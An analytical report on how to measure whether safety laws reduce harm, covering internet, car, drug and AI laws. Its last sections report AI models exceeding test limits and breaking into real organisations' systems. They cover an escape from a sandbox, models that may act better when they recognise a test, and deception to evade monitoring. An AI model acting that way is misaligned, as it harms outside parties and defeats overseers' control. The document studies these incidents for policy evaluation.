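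Hours of play are only a surrogate for what worried the government, which was addiction, eyesight and schoolwork. A boy who stops gaming at nine and then watches videos until midnight is no better off. A limit on the time children spend with AI companions would raise the same problem. It might also be harder to enforce, because a Chinese game needs a government licence, while a chatbot can run on a home computer.

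### When another site is one search away

Since 2023, about half of US states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages, while some of its competitors ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues, used Google search data and a synthetic control for each state to estimate how the laws changed searches. Three months after a law, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the leading site that didn't comply had risen by 48 percent, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, by 24 percent.

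The effect on total searches depends on how popular the two sites were beforehand, because each percentage change is relative to that site's own earlier searches. If each had 100 searches, the new figures would be 49 and 148, and the total would hardly change. If Pornhub had 200 and the other site 100, the new figures would be 98 and 148, an overall fall of 18 percent. Even that fall may exaggerate the effect, because a VPN makes a user's Google searches appear to come from another place.

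This is some of the clearest evidence of displacement caused by an internet law, but it is weak evidence of how children respond. Most of the people searching were presumably adults who didn't want to upload an identity card, and a 12-year-old who used to stumble on pornography may behave differently from a man who goes looking for it. The study also measured searches rather than what people saw. That matters because sites that ignore age checks may also be careless about illegal videos.

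A nudify ban that only the large app stores obey could have the same result. More people might give up, though, because running an image model at home takes more skill than visiting another website.

Displacement caused a different kind of harm after the US laws known as FOSTA-SESTA, which in April 2018 made websites liable for knowingly promoting prostitution or assisting sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads in March, after Congress passed the laws. The FBI used older statutes to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex advertising, five days before the president signed them. A study of that spring therefore can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the seizure. The same problem arises with the deepfake vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes.

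In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. It also found that the advertising had moved to sites hosted abroad, which made it harder for investigators to get evidence because, unlike Backpage, those sites often didn't answer police requests. The auditors didn't estimate how many people were trafficked before and after the laws, so their report doesn't establish whether the laws did more good than harm. But it shows that moving a harm elsewhere can make it worse if the new host cooperates less with police.

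### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is among the most studied internet laws, but economists have mostly studied its effects on companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google Play to leave and halved the number of new ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent in the week after the law took effect.

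Researchers can count apps and suppliers online, but nobody has a comparable count of people harmed by an employer, a stalker or a fraudster who misused their data. The losses the GDPR caused are therefore much easier to measure than its benefits. These studies would have found much the same thing if the law had prevented a great deal of harm, so they can't show on their own that it was a mistake. Studies of the EU AI Act could easily have the same gap, because it is also a broad law with many duties, and because companies record compliance costs in their accounts but nobody records the injustices a law prevents.

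### Australia's under-16 restriction

Australia planned how to evaluate its law before the law took effect, which is rare. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December, and will keep surveying them for two years. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the researchers will also link the answers to school test results, medical visits and prescriptions. They will record how some of the children use their phones too, which will give them data that doesn't depend on a child's memory or honesty.

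eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) gave the first count of compliance in January. The 4.7 million accounts amount to more than two for each of Australia's roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15.

The survey's results are very different. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, gave before the restriction and about three months after it.

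| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about 10 percentage points, which would be some 200,000 children nationwide. Many of the 4.7 million accounts must therefore have been duplicates, abandoned, or soon replaced. Use fell even less than account ownership because anyone can watch YouTube without logging in.

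The platforms had done little to find out who was under 16. Half of the children who still had an account said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 percent said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN. If the platforms become stricter, more children may use VPNs or similar workarounds, so the 7 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many would get around a well-enforced rule.

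The survey found no change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing, but it had almost no chance of detecting an improvement, so this isn't evidence that the restriction doesn't help. Only 13 percent of the children lost all their accounts. If that raised their wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all children would rise by 0.026. A survey of 803 children could reliably detect only a change of roughly 0.1 or more, and the full sample of about 4,000 a change of roughly 0.05 or more. Unless the platforms remove many more children, the evaluation may never find an effect on the average child, even if the children who lost their accounts are happier.

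The increase in messaging looks like displacement, but the season could also explain it. The survey before the restriction took place around the end of the Australian school year, and the next one in March and April. Children also reported doing more homework in the later survey, which eSafety attributes to the time of year. Their use of AI chatbots didn't change significantly.

Comparing teenagers under 16 with slightly older ones, whom the law doesn't cover, helps to separate the law's effect from seasonal changes. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same period. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those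 over 16. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger teenagers too, the law had a larger effect than the small fall suggests. But the sample is small, and the older teenagers may use social media more each month simply because they are growing up.

The restriction may also have had a harmful side effect. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 percent. A girl who hides her account may be slower to tell her mother that somebody is threatening her. The finding also casts doubt on evidence from parents. *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?* (Howell 2026) examines the regulator's first compliance report, which relied on a survey of 898 parents, many of whom may have been wrong about their own children.

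The most important measurement, whether children encounter less harm online since the law took effect, is still missing. In a survey before the law, eSafety (2025) found that 7 in 10 children aged 10 to 15 had encountered harmful content online, such as fight videos or posts that encourage eating disorders. The three-month survey covered only compulsive use, and other harms were left for a survey in June and July 2026. By early December, eSafety had published no results from that survey on the project's website, *Social media age restrictions evaluation*. According to Michael West Media's *‘A bit messy’*, the regulator had seen no discernible drop by March in under-16s' reports of cyberbullying and image-based abuse. Those reports are complaints, however, and a year of publicity about online safety may have encouraged children to make them.

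The regulator enforces the law it is evaluating, so it has an interest in the result. However, it has published its plan in advance, and outside academics, led by a group at Stanford University, review the work. Its findings so far have not been favorable to the law. The timetable is a more practical problem, because the government must review the law within two years of its start, but the evaluation's final report is due in early 2028. The review may be over before the best evidence is available.

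Laws that restrict chatbots for minors depend on finding out who is a minor, the same step that failed in Australia. California's reminder requirement applies only to users known to be minors, so a chatbot company that never asks users their age might have to remind very few of them.

### Which laws had their harm measured, and how long it took

| Law | Main measurement | Harm itself? | Displacement | From the law's start to a result |
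|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | Attacks on refugees | Yes | Would not hide the harm | 6 years |
| Breach notification | Complaints of identity theft | Yes, if reported | Not measured | 5 years, then revised after 8 |
| China's gaming limit | Hours of play | No | Partly covered | Almost 4 years |
| Age checks for pornography | Google searches | No | Large | About 2 years |
| FOSTA-SESTA | Prosecutions and where sites operate | No | Large, to other countries | 3 years |
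| GDPR | Apps and suppliers | No | Not measured | About 4 years |
| Australia's restriction | Accounts, use and wellbeing | In part | Possible early signs | 7 months, with the final report after 2 years |

Only two of the seven laws have a published estimate of their effect on the harm that prompted them, and those estimates took five years or more. At that pace, a good estimate of the effect of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty would arrive in 2031 or later, when the image models of 2026 will be long out of date. Australia produced results quickly, but they mainly concern accounts and use, and the wellbeing figures among them had too little statistical power to show much.

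Jiménez Durán and colleagues needed two kinds of data that researchers don't yet have for any AI law. The first was a record of the harm that other people had kept for their own reasons since well before the law. The second was a measure of how much a law that applied everywhere would affect each town. Such a measure may be possible for deepfakes, even though the federal ban covers every state. If companies or analysts can estimate how many people in each area used nudify apps before May 2025, researchers could check whether victimisation fell more where use had been heavy. They would still need to know how many victims each area had before the ban, and school records of past complaints may be the only source.

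## What studies of car, drug and product safety laws found

Researchers have a long record of harm from cars, which nobody has for AI. US road death rates go back to 1920, yet economists argued well into the 1980s about whether the first federal safety standards had saved any lives. Laws on new drugs and medicine bottles led to similar disputes.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

Congress passed a national car-safety act in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. According to Econlib, the features that became compulsory in those years included seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices.

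In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards hadn't reduced road deaths at all. A driver who speeds saves time but risks an injury. If a safer car makes the injury less likely, speeding becomes a better bargain, so the driver speeds more. This is called risk compensation. The number of deaths is

deaths = crashes × deaths per crash.

Suppose 1,000 crashes would kill 120 people in old cars but only 100 in safer ones. If drivers of the safer cars have 1,200 crashes, 120 people still die. Pedestrians are worse off, because padded dashboards don't protect them and they now face 20 percent more crashes.

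To test this, Peltzman used figures from before the standards to estimate how road deaths depended on economic conditions and other factors, then projected what the death rate would have been without the standards. The actual rate was about as high as the projection. The standards had saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians had died, and there were more non-fatal accidents.

The result depends heavily on the projection, because driving had been getting safer for decades. The death rate fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, according to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026). At that pace, it falls by 26 percent in ten years even without a new law, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that whole fall to the law. A projection can also be wrong in the other direction. If it is based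 on a fall of 5 percent a year when the rate would have fallen by only 3 percent a year without the law, then a law that has cut deaths by 19 percent after ten years will appear to have had no effect.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined different kinds of vehicle. If more people take up motorcycling, more people will die outside cars even if car drivers are as careful as ever. Robertson separated cars from motorcycles in the model, removed some unsuitable variables, and found that regulation had reduced deaths overall but had no effect on pedestrian deaths.

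Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly altered its result. Their own analysis indicated that the safety standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said that a student who handed it in today would have to redo it (Peltzman and Strong, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). But he still holds that any regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says that critics dispute the size of the response, not the theory. That seems right, because the theory doesn't require the offset to be complete. A driver who takes slightly more risk in a much safer car is still safer.

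### Crash records

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has detailed records of fatal crashes starting in 1975, nine years after the act. The records list each vehicle and each person killed, so researchers no longer had to rely on national totals. NHTSA also began to evaluate its standards in 1975, as Kahane describes in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

One method compares cars built just before a manufacturer added a safety device with cars built just after. Cars stay in use for many years, so both groups are on the same roads at the same time, with the same petrol prices. The long-run improvement in road safety affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

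Another method compares the driver and front-seat passenger in the same car. Suppose that in crashes where only the driver wore a belt, 60 drivers died for every 100 passengers who died, and that where neither wore one, 110 drivers did. The belt then cut the driver's risk of death to 0.60/1.10, or 55 percent of what it would have been. Crash severity can't explain the difference, because both people were in the same crash.

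Neither method can fully answer Peltzman's argument, because the records cover only crashes. If belts led people to drive faster and crash more often, a comparison of people in crashes would still show that belts save lives. Maheshri and Winston think this flaw makes the methods unusable for policy. A test of risk compensation has to count all road deaths, including deaths of people the device doesn't protect.

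### Laws that made people wear seat belts

The 1968 standards put seat belts in cars, but belts protect only the people who wear them. According to Maheshri and Winston, 19 percent of Americans wore them in 1985. In December 1984, New York had become the first state to require belt use, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. Because states passed these laws at different times, as they did with breach notification laws, researchers could use the states without a law as a control group.

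Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997. They had data on deaths and on belt use, which observers had estimated by watching cars at intersections. They could therefore measure separately whether the laws made people wear belts and whether wearing belts reduced deaths. Their estimate of how much belt use reduced deaths depended on the comparison they used.

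| Comparison | Change in car occupants' deaths per mile when belt use is 10 percent higher |
|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% |
| Using only the changes in belt use that the laws brought about | −1.3% |

In the first row, higher seat-belt use is associated with more deaths, probably because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous rather than because seat belts cause deaths. Comparing each state with its own past removes the effect of differences between states that never change, such as mountains. But this doesn't correct for changes over time, such as a state government starting a seat-belt campaign because its roads have become deadlier.

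The last row addresses that problem with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the changes in belt use that followed a change in the law. The method works only if states didn't time their laws to match changes in road danger. Cohen and Einav argue that they didn't, because the timing depended largely on crowded legislative calendars and governors' priorities, and opponents mostly objected on grounds of personal freedom.

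Seat belt laws increased belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 where they needed another reason for the stop (secondary enforcement). Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly, so there was no clear sign that drivers took more risks because they were wearing belts (risk compensation). But a small increase would be easy to miss, because only about 5,000 people in these groups died each year, compared with 35,000 car occupants.

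Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 that the government's road safety agency, NHTSA, expected.

Their main result has held up. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced it and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and grow over time. Primary laws reduced occupants' deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Before states adopted primary laws, their deaths followed the same trend as in other states, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the drop. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. A few versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars, but most showed no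 change.

Maheshri and Winston say the state-level studies found that seat belts reduce deaths by around 10 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent in estimates from crash tests and crash records. They attribute the gap to bias in the crash-based estimates. Much of it probably has a simpler explanation. The crash-based estimates measure how much a belt protects its wearer, while the state-level studies measure how much total deaths fall when more people wear belts. Suppose a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, and a primary law raises belt use from 31 to 53 percent. Of every 1,000 people who would die if nobody wore a belt, about 860 die before the law and 762 after it, a fall of 11.5 percent, even though each belt works as well as the crash tests suggest.

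The fall Anderson and colleagues found is somewhat smaller than that. Belted drivers may take a little more risk. Cautious people, who seldom crash, are also more likely to obey a belt law, so the law has the least effect on the drivers most likely to crash.

### How many lives the standards saved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. Estimates like this start from the number of people who died. If 55 people die while wearing seat belts, and belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, then 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved 45.

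That calculation depends heavily on the 45 percent figure. If belts cut the risk by only 25 percent once drivers' behaviour is taken into account, the same 55 deaths imply about 18 lives saved. But NHTSA's total is so large that even a big error would not change the conclusion. A third of it would still be more than 280,000 people.

The number also includes more than the law's effect, because carmakers installed some devices before the law required them. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separate the devices they attribute to the standards from those that companies adopted voluntarily.

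| 1968–2019, in trillions of 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Attributed to the standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, including extra fuel | 0.46 | 0.59 | 1.05 |
| Benefits, including quality of life | 6.4 | 10.9 | 17.3 |

If deaths divide in the same way as benefits, the standards prevented about 540,000 of the 860,000. This split is uncertain. A company that installed airbags early may have done so because it expected a rule, in which case the split understates the law's effect. Other companies might have installed them a few years later without a rule. IIHS, a research institute that US car insurers fund, began its own crash tests in 1995 to push designs beyond the federal standards, which gave carmakers another reason to improve.

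State laws and public habits contributed too. The Regulatory Review describes an earlier NHTSA estimate that 613,501 lives had been saved by 2012, 329,715 of them by seat belts. Most of those people would have died if belt use had stayed as low as it was in 1985.

US road deaths fell by 16 percent over the 23 years to 2002, while those in Britain, Canada and Australia fell by 46 to 51 percent, according to Science Serving Society. These totals aren't adjusted for increases in driving, and the other countries had safety laws of their own. A country can save many lives with safer cars and still fall behind in road safety, so the figures don't show that the US standards failed.

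### Drugs that never reached the market

People keep using cars after a safety rule changes them, so researchers can count later injuries and deaths. Drug regulators often prevent harm by keeping a drug off the market, which leaves no users whose outcomes researchers can count.

Before 1962, a US company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency rejected it. The sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, never got approval because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, considered the tests inadequate. But doctors could give it to patients as an experiment. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 Americans received it, 624 of them known to be pregnant, and that ten deformed babies were born to American women who took it.

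Congress responded with amendments that required proof of effectiveness, gave the FDA control over human trials and in effect ended automatic approval. Far fewer new drugs followed. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas count 233 drugs based on new chemical compounds in 1957–1961, 93 in 1962–1966 and 76 in 1967–1971.

Peltzman published a cost-benefit analysis of the amendments in 1973, two years before the paper on cars. If doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, Peltzman reasoned, sales of a new drug should have dropped once they found out that it didn't work. Sales hardly dropped over four years, so there had been little waste for the law to prevent. Seidman gives the estimates:

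| Effect of the 1962 amendments on consumers | Per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 to −$400 million |
| Less competition | −$50 million |

Peltzman put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year. He calculated the largest item by using the demand for medicines from 1948 to 1962 to project how many new drugs there would have been without the law, then attributing the entire shortfall to the law.

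Grabowski and colleagues criticise that step, because other things could have reduced the number of new drugs. Chemists may have made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better science had made safety tests more expensive, and companies might have run them without being required to, to protect their reputations. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. They quote the economist Stanley Lebergott, who said that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

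They proposed Britain as a control group because its drug companies were similar to American ones but worked under very different rules. A former head of the FDA said the number of new drugs had also fallen in Britain, France and Germany. The American count of new drugs fell by 140 from 1957–1961 to 1962–1966. If Britain's had fallen by 40 percent over the same years (an invented figure), then 93 of the 140 would probably have been lost even without the amendments, and the law would account for the other 47.

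Britain is an imperfect control because British companies that hope to sell in America have to meet American rules. The amendments may therefore have discouraged research in Britain too, in which case the comparison would understate their effect.

William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, compared the two countries by listing which drugs were available in each from 1962 to 1971. The United States lagged well behind. Whether that was bad for Americans depends on which drugs they were missing.

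None of this work settles whether the amendments saved lives, because fewer new drugs doesn't necessarily mean worse health. Peltzman tried to compare the harm from an occasional thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, but Seidman calls that comparison "highly speculative". Suppose longer testing causes 1,000 deaths a year by delaying good drugs, and prevents disasters that would each kill 5,000 people. The law then saves lives on balance if such disasters would otherwise happen more than once every five years, but nobody knows how often they would happen. The FDA can't identify the patients it saved by rejecting a drug, and deaths caused by the late arrival of a cure are recorded as deaths from the disease.

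A licensing system for AI models would create the same problem, unless another country allowed the models that the regulator refused. In that case, researchers could compare the two countries, as Wardell did with drugs.

### Child-resistant bottles

The US government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin in 1972, under a 1970 law on poisonous household products. The rule was meant to reduce the number of small children poisoned by aspirin, a narrow aim with an outcome that is easy to define.

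In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that safety caps had not produced the expected fall in aspirin poisonings. Poisonings from painkillers that didn't yet need a safety cap had gone up. Viscusi suggested that the caps had lulled parents into leaving medicines within reach. Some people found the caps so annoying that they left the bottles open.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the rule, later studied deaths instead of poisonings and reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1996 study of prescription medicines, he estimated that the caps had reduced children's deaths by up to 45 percent, or about 460 deaths over two decades. In a 2002 study of aspirin, he estimated a 34 percent reduction, or about 90 deaths. He had to account for families buying less aspirin for children, partly because doctors had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

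Deaths are probably a better measure than calls to poison centres, because changes in reporting affect them less. A worried parent may phone a poison centre after a child swallows one tablet. But Viscusi's explanation could still be partly right, since the caps may save many children while making some parents careless. Parental controls on chatbots could also have both effects. A study that looked only at children whose parents switched the controls on would miss the carelessness of parents who assumed the default settings were enough.

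### How long a credible estimate took

| Law | An early estimate | A more credible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car standards, 1968 | 1975: no lives saved | 1984, after 16 years: tens of thousands saved in the 1970s |
| State seat-belt laws, from December 1984 | 1988: fewer occupants killed | 2003, after almost 19 years: the same, with no clear rise in other deaths |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | 1973: a net loss to consumers | None for the effect on health |
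| Child-resistant caps on aspirin, 1972 | 1984: no clear benefit | 2002, after 30 years: about a third fewer deaths |

A legislator who relied on the early estimates for car standards or safety caps might have repealed a law that was saving lives. Capable economists made these estimates using real data. They went wrong mainly in how they estimated what would have happened without the law, or in which harm they counted.

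Some of the delay was avoidable. More than 30 states had seat-belt laws by the end of 1988, so someone could probably have done a study like Cohen and Einav's ten years sooner. Economists now use such methods routinely, but researchers studying an AI law would still have to wait for enough harm to occur and for enough places to adopt the law at different times.

### What cars had that AI mostly lacks

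Researchers could study car safety partly because cars changed slowly. A seat belt from 1975 works much like one from 1995, so an estimate published in 2003 was still useful. An equally slow study of today's chatbots would probably describe products no longer in use.

The injury was also clearly defined. Federal records count anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash, whereas people can disagree about whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Governments had counted road deaths and miles driven for other reasons long before anyone proposed the standards. Old cars that stayed on the road gave researchers a control group, but an AI company can replace a model for all its users overnight, leaving no one on the old version to compare them with.

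However, AI systems can record far more than cars have. Maheshri and Winston's main complaint about the car data is that police write a report only after a crash. A chatbot company can keep every conversation, including those in which nothing went wrong, and a hiring platform can keep every applicant's score. Maheshri and Winston expect sensors and cameras to provide similar records of driving. They are most hopeful about driverless cars, because software makes the decisions instead of a person whose willingness to take risks is unknown. Researchers can already measure these cars' crash rates.

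Detailed records can also reveal natural experiments. Maheshri and Winston describe research on driver-assistance features, which manufacturers added to some versions of a car before adding them to otherwise identical versions. AI companies often introduce a feature to some users first. If they introduced a legally required safeguard this way and shared the data, researchers could learn its effect in months.

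So the logs could well make some AI laws quicker to test than car standards were, but they mostly record use rather than harm. A hiring tool's log shows an applicant's score but not what happened to the applicant afterward. The study of China's gaming limits had data on billions of hours of play, but the data didn't show which players were children. A company that could face lawsuits over its logs also has a reason to delete them, whereas the police who record car crashes have no stake in whether Ford's cars look safe.

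Researchers who studied seat belts could find information about the car, the belt and the death in the same crash report. A study of whether an AI safeguard prevented suicides would require matching a company's conversation records with hospital medical records, and getting permission to use both.

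## Evidence about rare and catastrophic harms

Researchers could study seat belts because tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, but the events that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, targets may never happen. Counting them before and after the law therefore won't show whether it works. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

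### Why counting fails

Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So n years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/n a year, a result known as the "rule of three". One year without a catastrophe is compatible with a rate of up to about three a year, and ten years without one are compatible with a rate of up to about one every three years.

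SB 53 completes its first year at the end of December 2026. If that year passes without a catastrophe, the public will have learned very little about whether the law reduced the risk, especially if there were no catastrophes in the years before it either. The record would look the same whether the law removed a serious danger or there was hardly any danger to remove.

Even if catastrophes did occur, a researcher would need many of them to detect a law's effect on their rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that the law halved the rate at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher would need about 46 expected events before the law and 23 in an equal period after it.

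The figure of 46 comes from how much counts vary by chance. The square root of a count of random events has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the average count, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. For 80 percent power, the expected difference must be 2.8 times that standard deviation, or 1.98. If the law halves an expected count of m, the difference is √m − √(m/2), or 0.293√m, which reaches 1.98 when m is about 46.

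| Events per year before the law | Years of data needed on each side of the law |
|---|---|
| 24 | about 2 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 460 |
| 0.01 | 4,600 |

Smaller effects take far more data to detect. If the law reduced the rate by 14 percent instead of by half, the researcher would need about 740 events from before the law. These figures also assume that nothing else changes the rate.

### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

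In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of errors and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others across the aviation industry, and it removes the names from them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system is good at finding hazards, such as a confusing chart, but because reports are voluntary, their number doesn't show how often close calls happen.

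Nuclear regulators also estimate how close each event came to causing serious damage. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed "precursors", which are events that removed some of a reactor's protections against core damage. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given how often the remaining equipment and operators fail. The commission counts the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

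For example, suppose a pump breaks, the backup pump fails once in 200 attempts, and operators fail to fix the problem once in 10. The chance of core damage is then 1 in 2,000. Twenty such events a year would mean 0.01 expected accidents a year, or one per century. If a new rule requires a second backup that fails once in 10 attempts, the estimate falls to one per thousand years, and analysts can calculate this without waiting for accidents to happen.

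The calculation depends on the model of the plant. It multiplies the pumps' failure rates, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. But at Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

Precursors can give warning of a serious accident. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later, the same combination of a stuck valve and reduced emergency cooling partly melted the core of a reactor of the same make at Three Mile Island.

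But a count of minor incidents can be a poor guide to disasters. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared established US airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates, and if anything had lower ones. A near miss predicts an accident if the same sequence of failures could end in one. Turbulence that breaks a passenger's ankle has little in common with a flight into a mountain, whereas the United and TWA flights went wrong in the same way, as did the two reactors.

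To use near misses as evidence about a law, a researcher has to know something about the second factor in this relation:

accidents = near misses × chance that a near miss becomes an accident.

If the chance that a near miss becomes an accident stays the same, a law that halves near misses also halves the expected number of accidents, and the researcher doesn't need to know how large that chance is. With AI, the chance will probably change. Suppose near misses fall from 40 to 20 a year, but more capable models raise the chance that each becomes a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected catastrophes then rise from 0.004 to 0.01 a year. Reactor analysts could catch such a change because they have a model of the plant, but nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped AI agent might go on to kill 50 people.

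### Close calls with AI agents

AI has one advantage over aircraft and reactors in that testers can put a model in the same situation many times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

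That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. Testers would need about 190 runs of each model, a manageable number, to detect that a later model did this half as often. But the rate comes from a test in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. It is weak evidence of how often the model would do such things in an office. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

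The number of close calls a company counts in its ordinary work depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which its models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from frontier AI, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million records, used its own model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no more cases as serious.

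The first search implies about 2 incidents per 100,000 records, and the last implies less than 1 per 100 million. The incidents are nearly the same, but the last search has a much larger denominator because it covered a great deal of work with little opportunity for a break-in.

The scan also suggests a way to get the baseline that most studies of AI laws lack. An AI company that has kept its records can search those from before and after a law with the same tools, whereas an airline can't recover close calls that no pilot wrote down in 1973. If outsiders checked the search, and it counted only work in which a model could have escaped, a fall in the rate would be decent evidence of safer practice. If the rate fell at companies under the law but not similarly elsewhere, that would be evidence that the law caused the fall.

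### What developers must report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four types of critical safety incident.

| Type of incident | Harm it must cause |
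|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | The resulting harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

Only the last type covers near misses, and it leaves out deception in tests designed to provoke it. Legislators chose this narrow scope. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Another, from the California State Assembly, describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", but the definition can exclude a high-risk event such as a model escaping without injuring anyone. Developers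 must therefore report mainly events that are too rare to produce useful counts.

The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was a close call of this kind. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the type of test OpenAI was running. The exemption is narrower than that. It covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Regardless of the exemption, the attack would have fallen outside most of the law's definition because no one was reported killed or injured.

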